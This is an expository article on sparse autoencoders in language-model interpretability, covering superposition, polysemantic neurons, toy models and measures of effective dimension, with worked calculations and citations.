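# Sparse autoencoders, effective dimension and the separation of polysemantic neurons into monosemantic features

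## Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that converts the internal activity of a larger network into a longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero on any given input. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks compute their outputs, use sparse autoencoders mostly on language models. They adopted the method because a single neuron often has no single meaning. On the usual account, a layer represents more properties of the text than it has neurons, and the autoencoder gives each property its own dimension by spreading the layer's activity over more dimensions. Some writers call this raising the layer's effective dimension (loosely, the number of independent directions or features in use).

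### Activation vectors, neurons and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer produces a list of *d* numbers called the activation vector, where *d* is the layer's width. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly with two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, in which the vector passed from layer to layer has 512 and 1,024 entries respectively.

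Activation vectors differ depending on where in the model they are taken. Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Both add their outputs to a running sum called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself; every layer takes its input from the stream through one matrix and adds its result back through another.

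Inside the MLP, the first matrix expands the stream vector, typically to four times its width. A nonlinear function then acts on each coordinate separately, and a second matrix maps the result back to the stream's width. Strictly speaking, a neuron is one coordinate of the expanded vector after the nonlinear function.

If someone rotated the axes of the residual stream and adjusted every matrix that touches it to compensate, the model's outputs would stay the same, but each coordinate of the stream would hold a different mixture of the old ones. So there is no theoretical reason to expect a coordinate of the stream to be more meaningful than any other direction. Inside the MLP, a rotation before the nonlinear function would change the output, because the function acts on each coordinate separately. Researchers therefore say that the MLP has a "privileged basis" and that the stream has none.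 For this reason, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates of a privileged basis, though other authors often use it for stream coordinates as well.

The theory is slightly wrong, because some stream coordinates are special in trained models. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, a 2023 report by Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, provisionally traces this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates separately for each coordinate. Being special does not seem to make these coordinates meaningful, because Cunningham and colleagues found stream coordinates no easier to interpret than random directions.

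The distinction also matters in practice. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the units that the model Llama 3.1 8B uses to match verbs to their subjects. They needed about a hundredth as many units when they used true neurons as when they used coordinates of the MLP's output, which has already passed through the second matrix. They suspect that the privileged basis explains the gap.

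### Features as directions

An activation vector is an arrow in a space of *d* dimensions, and a direction in that space is an arrow of length 1. The dot product of a vector and a direction is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and it measures how far the vector extends along that direction. For the vector (3, 4), the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, and the direction (0.8, −0.6) gives 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. A neuron's value is the dot product of the activation vector with the direction that has a 1 in that neuron's place and 0 everywhere else. Studying a layer neuron by neuron therefore means studying *d* particular directions out of infinitely many.

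A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French. The term has no fully satisfactory definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the third, but acknowledged that it is slightly circular.

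They were more confident that features correspond to directions. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, where taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" lands near "queen". If the idea holds generally, an activation vector **x** is a weighted sum

$$\mathbf{x} = a_1\mathbf{g}_1 + a_2\mathbf{g}_2 + \dots + a_n\mathbf{g}_n,$$

where **g**ⱼ is the direction of feature *j* and *a*ⱼ is its value on this token, zero when the feature is absent. Only this final sum has to be linear. The network may need a very complicated function of the text to arrive at *a*ⱼ.

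The formula also shows how a neuron can have several meanings. The neuron's value is the sum of all the active features' values, each multiplied by that feature's entry for the neuron. When several unrelated features have sizeable entries for the same neuron, it responds to all of them and is called polysemantic. A unit that responds to only one feature is called monosemantic.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe one of the 512 neurons in a one-layer language model, which responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A high value on that neuron is weak evidence about the input, since any of the four could have caused it. They also warn against judging a neuron by the inputs that excite it most, because many neurons that look monosemantic at their highest activations respond to a mix of inputs at lower ones.

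### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are directions that need not line up with neurons, the task is to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder attempts this in two steps, here in the version that Cunningham and colleagues used. The encoder turns the activation vector **x** into a code **c** of *m* numbers:

$$\mathbf{c} = \mathrm{ReLU}(M\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b})$$

*M* is a matrix with *m* rows, and each row **f**ᵢ is a direction in the layer's original space. The encoder takes the dot product of **x** with each row, adds the corresponding entry of the bias **b**, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The biases were negative in practice, so coordinate *i* of the code stays at zero until **x** extends far enough along **f**ᵢ. Each coordinate of the code is called a latent rather than a feature, because whether latents match the network's features is disputed.

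The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector from the same directions, weighted by the code:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = M^{\top}\mathbf{c} = c_1\mathbf{f}_1 + c_2\mathbf{f}_2 + \dots + c_m\mathbf{f}_m$$

The *m* directions form the dictionary. Using one matrix for both steps assumes that the direction that detects a feature also represents it. Bricken and colleagues trained separate matrices, so the two directions could differ.

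Training adjusts *M* and **b** to minimise a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \alpha\,(c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_m)$$

The squared error penalises poor reconstruction, but it is not enough on its own. With *m* = 2*d*, the autoencoder could give every original coordinate two latents, one for its positive part and one for its negative part, and copy any input perfectly without separating anything. The second term penalises the total activity in the code, which rules out such solutions when a sparser one is available. It stands in for a count of the active latents, which gradient-based training cannot use directly because a count changes in jumps. The constant α sets the strength of this penalty, and raising it makes fewer latents fire but worsens the reconstruction. The rows of *M* have fixed length because training could otherwise avoid the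 penalty by shrinking the code and lengthening the directions.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses three features that share two dimensions. Their directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, so the dot product of any two is −½. Suppose that a dictionary contains exactly these directions, with biases of zero, and that only the first feature is active, with value 2. The input's dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and the resulting code (2, 0, 0) reconstructs the input exactly.

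When the first two features are both active with value 1, each reduces the other's reading by ½. The code is then (½, ½, 0), and the reconstruction is half as long as it should be. The scheme therefore depends on few features being active at once.

The penalty also shrinks the code slightly. With α = 0.1, the code with the lowest loss for the single feature of value 2 is 1.95, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small reconstruction error. Later autoencoders are designed to remove this shrinkage.

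The expansion ratio *R* of a sparse autoencoder is its number of latents *m* divided by its input dimension *d*. A dictionary with *R* above 1 is overcomplete. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries on the same 512 neurons with between 512 latents (*R* = 1) and 131,072 latents (*R* = 256). Researchers choose *m* without knowing the number of features *n*, so a dictionary with a million latents is not evidence that a million features exist.

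L0 is the average number of latents active per input. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) compares two autoencoders, one with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 116, the other with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 93. In both, fewer than 1% of the latents are active on average.

A dead latent never, or almost never, activates. In the dictionary of 4,096 latents that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, 168 did not activate on any of 100 million examples. Shi and colleagues cite work at OpenAI in which up to 90% of latents in very wide dictionaries died without countermeasures, while 7% died in a dictionary of 16 million latents trained with them. Dead latents make *R* misleading. In some MLP dictionaries with *R* = 2, Cunningham and colleagues found too few live latents to form an overcomplete dictionary.

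Researchers train the autoencoder after the language model has finished training. Cunningham and colleagues ran the finished model over a large collection of text, saved the activation vectors at one layer, and trained the autoencoder on 5 to 50 million of them, which took under an hour on a single graphics processor. The language model's weights do not change, and its layer still has *d* dimensions, since the wider space exists only in the autoencoder.

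### The claim in four premises

Bereska and Gavves's review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) presents the sparse autoencoder as a proposed solution to polysemantic neurons, in which an encoder expands the dimension while keeping the code sparse. Later work sometimes treats this proposal as settled fact. For example, *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states that these networks "undo this polysemanticity". That claim rests on four premises, each of which needs its own evidence.

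1. **The layer carries more features than it has dimensions.** In the notation above, *n* is larger than *d*, an arrangement known as superposition. Otherwise *d* well-chosen directions could serve every feature, and the extra width would be unnecessary. Polysemantic neurons do not establish this premise by themselves. Shi and colleagues point out that two features at right angles, turned 45 degrees away from the neuron axes, make both neurons respond to both features although nothing is crowded.

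2. **Each feature is one direction, and few are active at once.** The number active, *k*, must be small for the reason that the three directions in the plane illustrate. The first half of the premise may have exceptions: in some models, days of the week and months lie on circles, which take up two dimensions, though researchers dispute how to read this.

3. **A wider code trained to be sparse gives each feature its own coordinate.** Nothing in the loss refers to features. It rewards accurate reconstruction and low activity, so the premise requires an argument that the cheapest code is also the one that lists the network's features. An autoencoder will return some sparse code even for a layer that violates the first two premises.

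4. **Those coordinates have single meanings where the neurons did not.** This is a comparison, and it can fail on either side. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* reports less overlap between concepts among latents than in the original model, but some polysemantic latents remain. From the other side, Arora and colleagues dispute that neurons are as poor a unit of analysis as the field has assumed.

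The claim matters because a network has far too many possible internal states to inspect one by one, so researchers can make progress only if the states break down into parts that they can understand separately. Bricken and colleagues argue that such parts would let researchers monitor a model for a particular feature, or change its behaviour predictably by changing that feature's value. Cunningham and colleagues mention a more distant goal, "enumerative safety", in which a complete and understandable list of a model's features would support a guarantee that the model will not, for example, deceive its users.

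## Why one neuron responds to several features

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the earliest mention of polysemantic neurons in machine learning to a 2016 paper on image networks, and quotes a 2017 description of a neuron that responded to two kinds of animal face and to car bodies. Polysemantic neurons are common in language models. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* cites a study in which GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for each of the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons, less than 2% of the total. The remaining neurons are not necessarily all polysemantic, because some may follow no pattern at all.

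The reason one neuron responds to several features is less certain, and it determines whether the extra width of a sparse autoencoder helps. If the layer has enough dimensions for its features, a simpler method may separate them.

### Storing sparse features in a narrow layer

Nobody can look up the true features of a language model, so Elhage and colleagues built small networks whose features they had chosen themselves. An input is a list of *n* feature values. Each value is zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a vector **x** of *d* numbers, with *d* smaller than *n*, by taking the weighted sum of feature directions introduced earlier. It then tries to read every value back:

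$$\hat a_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{g}_j\cdot\mathbf{x} + b_j)$$

The toy network models the layer itself, and a sparse autoencoder would be applied afterwards to extract what the layer has stored. Training adjusts the directions and biases to minimise the squared error in each value, weighted by the importance that the experimenters assign to each feature. The directions can have any length, and a feature that the network drops ends up with a direction of length near zero.

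Before the bias and the ReLU, the reading of feature *j* has two parts:

$$\mathbf{g}_j\cdot\mathbf{x} = \|\mathbf{g}_j\|^2 a_j + \sum_{i\neq j}(\mathbf{g}_i\cdot\mathbf{g}_j)\,a_i$$

The first term is the signal, and the sum is the interference. Every other active feature adds to the interference in proportion to its overlap with feature *j*.

A network with *d* dimensions and no ReLU does not benefit from storing more than *d* features, so training keeps the *d* most important and drops the rest. A network with the ReLU, 20 features and 5 dimensions also keeps only the 5 most important when every feature is always active. As the features become sparser, it starts to store additional ones along overlapping directions, at first in pairs that point in opposite directions. The less important features share dimensions first, while the most important keep their own until sparsity is higher.

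Shi and colleagues work through a case small enough to check by hand. Two features, each either 0 or 1, are independently active with probability *p*, and the layer has one dimension. If the layer stores only the first feature and the second is always read as 0, the expected squared error is *p*. If the layer stores them in opposite directions, it holds *a*₁ − *a*₂. A positive value then means the first feature and a negative value the second, and the ReLU readings are wrong only when both are active and cancel. The expected error is 2*p*². At *p* = 0.1, the error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.1 with one feature dropped. This comparison slightly favors sharing because it omits a bias, which could set the dropped feature's reading to its average value and lower the error from dropping it to 0.09. Even with the bias, sharing gives a lower error whenever *p* is below one third.

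When Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity of two such features and the importance of the second, the trained networks seemed to jump between dropping a feature, sharing the dimension and giving all of it to one feature. They call these jumps phase changes. There may be other outcomes. Shi and colleagues summarise a comment published with the paper, in which Tom McGrath calculated the loss exactly for a version without biases. He found a regime in which two important, frequently active features receive nearly the same direction, so the network confuses them.

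In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) proved bounds for a similar network that replaces the ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube, which shrinks small interference far more than a reading near 1. With features at right angles, or with no nonlinearity, the network can reduce the error by at most an amount proportional to *pd*. With the cube and overlapping directions, the best reduction grows as *pd*³, provided that there are more than *d*³ features and *p* is below roughly 1/*d*³. For *d* = 10, that is a hundredfold gain, up to constants that the proof doesn't determine, but each feature must be active on fewer than about one input in a thousand. For features that are active more often, the upper and lower bounds no longer match.

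### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues found that the best trained networks arrange the directions of five equally important features, each active on 5% of inputs, as a regular pentagon in two dimensions. The features are numbered around the circle, starting with **g**₁ = (1, 0). Each direction has an overlap of 0.309 (the cosine of 72 degrees) with each of its two neighbours and −0.809 (the cosine of 144 degrees) with each of the other two. The table shows the result for unit directions and a bias of −0.309 on every reading.

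| Features active, each at value 1 | Readings of features 1 to 5 | After the bias and the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309 | 0.691, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.309, 1.309, −0.5, −1.618, −0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.191, 0.618, 0.191, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.309, 0, 0, 0 |
| All five | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, the ReLU removes the negative readings and the bias removes the two small positive ones. The bias also lowers the active feature's value from 1 to 0.691, and it reduces a feature active at 0.3 to 0. Trained networks compensate by making the directions longer. With a length of 1.203 and a bias of −0.447, the network recovers a value of 1 exactly but still underestimates smaller values.

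Both coordinates of this layer are polysemantic. The first has the entries 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309 for the five features, so it responds to all of them. The second has 0, 0.951, 0.588, −0.588 and −0.951, so it responds to four. Choosing different axes would not make either coordinate monosemantic, because two axes cannot line up with five directions.

When features 1 and 3 are both active, the network makes the worst error in the table. It misses both and outputs feature 2, which is absent. No decoder could correct this with certainty, because the sum of **g**₁ and **g**₃ is exactly the vector that feature 2 alone would produce at a value of 0.618. When all five features fire equally, their directions cancel and the layer's activations are the same as when no feature is active. Such collisions are tolerable only because they are rare. If the features are independent and each is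 active 5% of the time, two or more are active on about 2.3% of inputs.

The toy layer has no nonlinearity, so its coordinates are neurons only in a loose sense. Elhage and colleagues also tested a version with a ReLU on the narrow layer, using ten features and five neurons. Some neurons then responded to a single feature, and more became polysemantic as the features became sparser. They note as a weakness that the ReLU does not help the network, and that training bypasses it where possible, for example by learning positive biases that keep every neuron above zero.

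### How much overlap is unavoidable

At most *d* directions can be at right angles to one another in *d* dimensions, so with more features some overlap is inevitable. For *n* directions of length 1, with *n* greater than *d*, the Welch bound gives the least possible value of the worst overlap:

$$\max_{i\neq j}|\mathbf{g}_i\cdot\mathbf{g}_j| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}}$$

A related bound covers the total:

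$$\sum_{i\neq j}(\mathbf{g}_i\cdot\mathbf{g}_j)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{n\,(n-d)}{d}$$

The bound follows from the *n* × *n* table of all dot products. Each direction's dot product with itself is 1, so the table's eigenvalues add up to *n*, and at most *d* of them are nonzero. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is at least *n*²/*d*, its value when the *d* eigenvalues are equal. Subtracting the *n* ones on the diagonal gives the bound on the dot products between different directions.

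The pentagon's total is exactly 7.5, the lower bound. Its largest overlap, 0.809 in absolute value, is above the Welch bound of 0.612 but is the smallest possible for five directions in a plane.

In wide layers the unavoidable overlap is much smaller. With 512 dimensions and 2,048 features, the Welch bound is 0.038, and it stays below about 0.044 however many features the layer holds. Small overlaps still add up when many features are active. If the overlaps are as small as the bound on the total allows and their signs are unrelated, 20 other features active at value 1 disturb a reading by about 0.17. With hundreds active, the noise would be comparable to the signal. A layer can therefore represent many more features than it has dimensions, but only if few of them are active at once.

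Overlap alone does not show that the layer stores anything usable, since a network could assign features to directions so carelessly that nothing could read them back. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, therefore define superposition by two conditions on a set of features:

1. **Interference.** The direction of every feature in the set has a nonzero dot product with that of at least one other.
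2. **Recoverability.** One decoder recovers every feature in the set to within a chosen tolerance, measured by the share of the feature's variance that the decoder accounts for.

How much of a feature can be recovered depends on the decoder. For the two opposite features above, with *p* = 0.05, the ReLU accounts for about 95% of each feature's variance, while the best linear decoder accounts for half. The definition also does not require more features than dimensions, since two features on opposite ends of one axis satisfy it even in a layer with a thousand unused dimensions. Premise 1 therefore needs the further claim that the recoverable features outnumber *d*.

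Prieto and colleagues also question whether interference is always noise. They recorded which of the 10,000 most frequent words (excluding common function words) occurred in each passage of real text, and trained an autoencoder to compress that list into a much narrower layer. The network used the fact that some words regularly occur together, so "December" added to the reading of "Christmas". In the pentagon, too, features 1 and 2 come back exactly right when they fire together. In the extreme case where the word counts vary in only *d* independent ways, a linear decoder recovers all the features without filtering. Related words shared directions most clearly in very narrow layers and in networks whose training penalised large weights.

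### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage of dimensions

A neuron can respond to several features because the features, although at right angles to each other, do not line up with the neurons. Rotating the axes then gives each feature its own coordinate. If this were the whole explanation, a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer of *d* neurons would need only *d* latents, or 2*d* if features also take negative values, because a latent cannot go below zero.

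A privileged basis creates an incentive for training to align a layer's features with its neurons, but the incentive may be weak. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out that misalignment does harm mainly on inputs where two features that share a neuron are both present. When features are sparse, those inputs are rare, and the randomness of training may outweigh the incentive. Some computations also work better when neurons respond to mixtures of features. For example, a small network can multiply two numbers *x* and *y* by approximating the squares of *x* + *y* and *x* − *y* and subtracting one from the other. Its neurons respond to both numbers, even though the network has only two quantities to represent.

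Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, showed that features can come to share a neuron by chance, even when there are neurons to spare. Their earlier research report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the mechanism in a toy network that penalises total activity. Training strengthens each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty reduces all weights at the same rate. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink to zero, until each feature is represented by a single neuron, usually the one that happened to match it best before training. Two features end up on the same neuron with probability 1/*d*, where *d* is the number of neurons. If their weights have the same sign, the features interfere until at least one is no longer represented by that neuron. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU at the output separates the features without interference,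 so they continue to share the neuron.

With *n* features this gives about *n*²/4*d* polysemantic neurons, or two or three for 100 features in 1,000 neurons. Adding neurons is a poor solution because collisions disappear only when *d* approaches *n*². A sparse autoencoder would need no more latents than the layer has dimensions, with two opposite directions for each shared neuron. A reader of the report objected that the training data never contained two features at once, so sharing neurons never had a downside. The reply was that unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, though the effect of co-occurrence still needed testing.

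A list of directions can't properly describe a layer if the size of an activation vector changes its meaning, or if the layer stores information in a code that doesn't use directions. A wider autoencoder might then approximate the activations more and more closely without arriving at a list of features. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes an experiment in which merely scaling one layer's activations changed an image network's label from "cougar" to "fire screen". It still expects directions to account for most of what networks do, because researchers can read many properties from activations with linear classifiers and change behaviour by adding vectors.

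*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) finds that shared word forms distort measures of polysemanticity in MLP neurons, which complicates all of these comparisons. A neuron that only detects the word "bank" may seem to represent both rivers and finance, but it doesn't need to be separated into several features.

### Evidence from trained language models

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for the toy model's patterns in the MLP neurons of seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse probes, which are simple classifiers that use a handful of neurons to predict whether a feature is present. One set of probes targeted 21 compound words such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. For each compound, they found many individual neurons that distinguished it almost perfectly from phrases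 containing only one of its words. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases.

Three neurons in one layer responded to "social security", and each also responded to other inputs. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination in the text. Two-word phrases are well suited to sharing neurons because only one can end at any given token. For these features *k* is therefore 1, the case in which the pentagon works well.

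The toy model also predicts that neurons that share features should have large incoming weights and strongly negative biases, which filter out interference. Gurnee and colleagues found this combination mainly in the first quarter of the layers. In the middle layers they found neurons that seemed to serve one broad feature each, such as text in French. Setting a single neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model and by 0.2% in the largest. Some features therefore appear to have their own neurons while many others share neurons, as in the toy networks. However, Gurnee and colleagues could not rule out that the neurons that seemed to serve one feature also respond to other, rare inputs.

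None of this shows that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The probes covered 21 phrases, while an early layer of even the smallest model has about 2,000 neurons. The argument that the phrases must outnumber the neurons rests on how many phrases exist in the language, and nobody counted how many the layer represents. A sum of three neurons is a direction that does not line up with the neuron axes, but this does not require more than *d* features, because *d* directions at right angles to one another could all be out of line with those axes. Gurnee and colleagues also point out that three neurons may jointly identify living female soccer players because one represents being alive, one being female and one playing soccer, in which case none of the three is polysemantic.

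A later test avoids the counting problem by looking at the end of the network, where the model scores every token in its vocabulary. Liu and colleagues (2025), whose work Shi and colleagues review, treated these tokens as the features, which far outnumber the model's dimensions. If interference between token directions limits performance, the loss should fall roughly as 1/*d* as the model's width *d* increases. In open language models, they fitted an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 for *d*, close to the predicted value of 1. Other mechanisms could produce a similar curve, however, and they did not measure the intermediate layers, where researchers usually apply sparse autoencoders.

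A probe can read features from an intermediate layer that the network does not use. Shi and colleagues describe a proof that suitable random, untrained MLP layers make every "both A and B" combination of sparse yes-or-no inputs readable. A layer can therefore contain more readable features than it has dimensions, and counting them does not show how many the network uses.

Small networks with known features allow a stricter test. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features and obtained a lower loss than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the others. According to Shi and colleagues, a follow-up found that this advantage came from an accidental mixing of inputs in the task and vanished when the mixing was removed. A third study trained a network on the task without the mixing. Under squared error, the network handled half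 the features and ignored the rest. When the researchers instead penalised the fourth power of the error, which weights large errors much more heavily, the network handled all 100. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron was used by ten to twelve features. Moving one feature's activity pattern onto another feature's neurons switched the network's output to the other feature in every pair tested. Training can therefore produce shared neurons that contribute to the network's output, but whether it does depends on the objective.

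A comparable demonstration for a layer inside a language model would need more than *d* directions that a decoder can read and that later layers use. In a 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from a shortage of dimensions and how much from rotation or accidents of training. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* says that superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of it, but includes no demonstration of the alternatives in real models either.

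## What it means to raise the effective dimension

The language model's layer keeps its *d* dimensions, so any rise in effective dimension must be in the autoencoder's code or in what a decoder can extract with its help. The term "effective dimension" has at least four senses, and whether it rises for a given autoencoder can depend on which one is used. It can rise in any of these senses even when individual latents have no single meaning.

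### Four measures

The crudest measure is the number of latents *m*, which the researcher chooses before training. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes an extreme case, an autoencoder with unlimited latents, only one of which may be active at a time. It can reconstruct every activation vector perfectly by giving each one its own latent, so its code is a lookup table with no structure. Interpretable latents don't require a large *m*, since Cunningham and colleagues found some in dictionaries with *R* below 1.

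Another approach is to count the independent directions in which the codes vary. The covariance matrix of the codes records how each pair of latents varies together over many inputs. Its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₘ are the variances along *m* perpendicular directions, and its rank is the number of eigenvalues above zero. The rank gives a direction with almost no variance the same weight as any other. The participation ratio corrects for this:

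$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{(\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_m)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \dots + \lambda_m^2}$$

It equals *r* when the variance is spread evenly over *r* directions, and falls towards 1 as a single direction comes to dominate.

Shi and colleagues instead define a "packing degree", which is the largest number of features in superposition that one decoder can recover to within a chosen tolerance, divided by *d*. It describes the layer rather than the autoencoder, and it depends on which decoders are allowed. Nobody can calculate it for a language model because the model's features are unknown.

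Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate a number of features from the autoencoder's activity. Let *p*ᵢ be latent *i*'s share of the total activity of all latents over a large sample of inputs. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

*F* equals *m* when all latents are equally active and 1 when a single latent accounts for all the activity. Dividing *F* by *d* gives their measure of superposition, the number of effective features per neuron.

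The rank, the participation ratio and *F* belong to one family of formulas, which ecologists use to count the species in a habitat:

$$\Big(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

With *q* = 0 the formula counts the shares above zero, as *q* approaches 1 it gives the exponential of the entropy, and with *q* = 2 it gives the participation ratio. More importantly, the measures differ in what the shares divide up. For the rank and the participation ratio, they are shares of variance along the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and rotating the axes of the code leaves them unchanged. A rotation can therefore turn a code with one meaning per coordinate into one where every coordinate is a mixture, without changing either number, so neither can show that latents are monosemantic. *F* does depend on the axes, but it is calculated only from how active each latent is, not from what the latent responds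 to.

### What the ReLU contributes

The encoder computes the code from the activation vector alone. Two inputs with the same activation vector receive the same code, so the code cannot contain information that the layer lacks. In the pentagon, for example, no autoencoder can distinguish features 1 and 3 together from a weaker feature 2. The code may also contain less information than the layer, because the ReLU discards readings below the threshold.

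Any increase in the rank of the covariance matrix has to come from the ReLU. Without it, the code would be *M***x** + **b**, with covariance matrix *M*Σ*M*ᵀ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the layer's activations. The rank of *M*Σ*M*ᵀ cannot exceed that of Σ, which is at most *d*, so even a linear encoder with a million latents would produce codes that vary in no more than *d* independent directions.

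The three directions at 120 degrees in a plane show how this happens. Suppose each feature is active alone, with value 1, on a quarter of inputs, and no feature is active on the remaining quarter. The activation vectors are then the three corners of a triangle and its centre. Their variance is ⅜ in every direction, so the rank and the participation ratio are both 2. Because the three directions add up to zero, the linear readings of any vector along them also add up to zero, so three linear latents would vary in only two independent ways.

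After the ReLU, the four codes are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0). Each latent has variance 3/16 and each pair has covariance −1/16, so the covariance matrix is

$$\frac{1}{16}\begin{pmatrix}3 & -1 & -1\\ -1 & 3 & -1\\ -1 & -1 & 3\end{pmatrix}$$

with eigenvalues ¼, ¼ and 1/16. The rank is now 3, and the participation ratio is

$$\frac{(9/16)^2}{33/256} = \frac{27}{11} \approx 2.45.$$

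The ReLU lifts the centre of the triangle out of the plane of the corners, so the four points become the corners of a tetrahedron. This increase in dimension depends on the data. If exactly one feature were active on every input, the centre would never occur, the codes would lie in a plane, and both measures would stay at 2.

Bereska and colleagues rejected eigenvalue-based measures because they held that the rank of the codes' covariance cannot exceed the number of neurons in the layer. That is correct for a linear encoder, but the triangle is a counterexample for an encoder with a ReLU.

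The earlier example of two features on a single line, stored as *x* = *a*₁ − *a*₂ and each active with probability *p*, shows what the ReLU does for a linear readout. The variance of each feature is *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of *x* is twice that, and the covariance of *a*₁ with *x* is *p*(1 − *p*). The best linear readout therefore explains this share of the first feature's variance:

$$\frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p)\cdot 2p(1-p)} = \frac12$$

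The result is the same for every *p*, so making the features rarer doesn't help a linear readout. Shi and colleagues calculate that with a code of two latents, ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*), the share is 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*), which approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

The table compares the layer with the code in both examples, taking *p* = 0.05 for the line.

| | Triangle: layer | Triangle: code | Line: layer | Line: code |
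|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Rank | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Participation ratio | 2 | 2.45 | 1 | 1.995 |
| Effective features *F* | – | 3 | – | 2 |
| Share of each feature's variance that the best linear readout explains | 8/9 | 1 | 1/2 | about 0.95 |

The last row gives the most defensible sense in which the autoencoder raises the effective dimension. With a tolerance of 10%, a linear decoder recovers both features from the code but neither from the line. A ReLU decoder could already recover both from the line, so the layer stores the same number of features as before, but simple linear methods can now recover them. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, covers when this is possible in larger cases.

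The code also makes some new classifications possible. On the line, *x* is 1 or −1 when exactly one feature is active and 0 when neither or both are, so no single threshold separates these two cases. In the code, the sum of the two latents is 1 when exactly one feature is active and 0 otherwise, so a single threshold on that sum separates them.

### What was already separable

Two classes of vectors are linearly separable if one flat cut through the space divides them. It would be easy to conclude from the last example that an autoencoder takes features that were not separable in the layer and makes them so. For the features that individual ReLU latents detect, this cannot be right. Latent *i* is active exactly when

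$$\mathbf{f}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + b_i > 0,$$

and the points where the left side equals zero form a flat cut through the layer's original space. If a latent is active whenever a feature is present and at no other time, that cut already separated the feature in *d* dimensions.

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) makes this a general point about autoencoder design. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders are both designed on the assumption that concepts are linearly separable in the layer. (JumpReLU sets each reading to zero below a learned threshold and leaves it unchanged above.) In the paper's experiments, both failed to identify concepts that weren't linearly separable. Real models may contain such concepts, for example where a feature depends on the length of the activation vector as well as its direction.

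This is consistent with a linear readout missing half of the variance on the line, because detecting a feature and reading its value are different tasks. The threshold *x* > ½ detects the first feature correctly on every input except those where both features are active. The first feature is absent at *x* = −1 and either absent or cancelled at *x* = 0. The ReLU maps both points to zero, but a linear readout of the value has to give them different values, which is why it does worse.

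"Exactly one feature is active" is different because neither latent detects it alone. It covers two separate regions of the line, one for each latent, and a cut through the code can combine them. The newly separable property is therefore a combination of latents, such as "any of these features is present".

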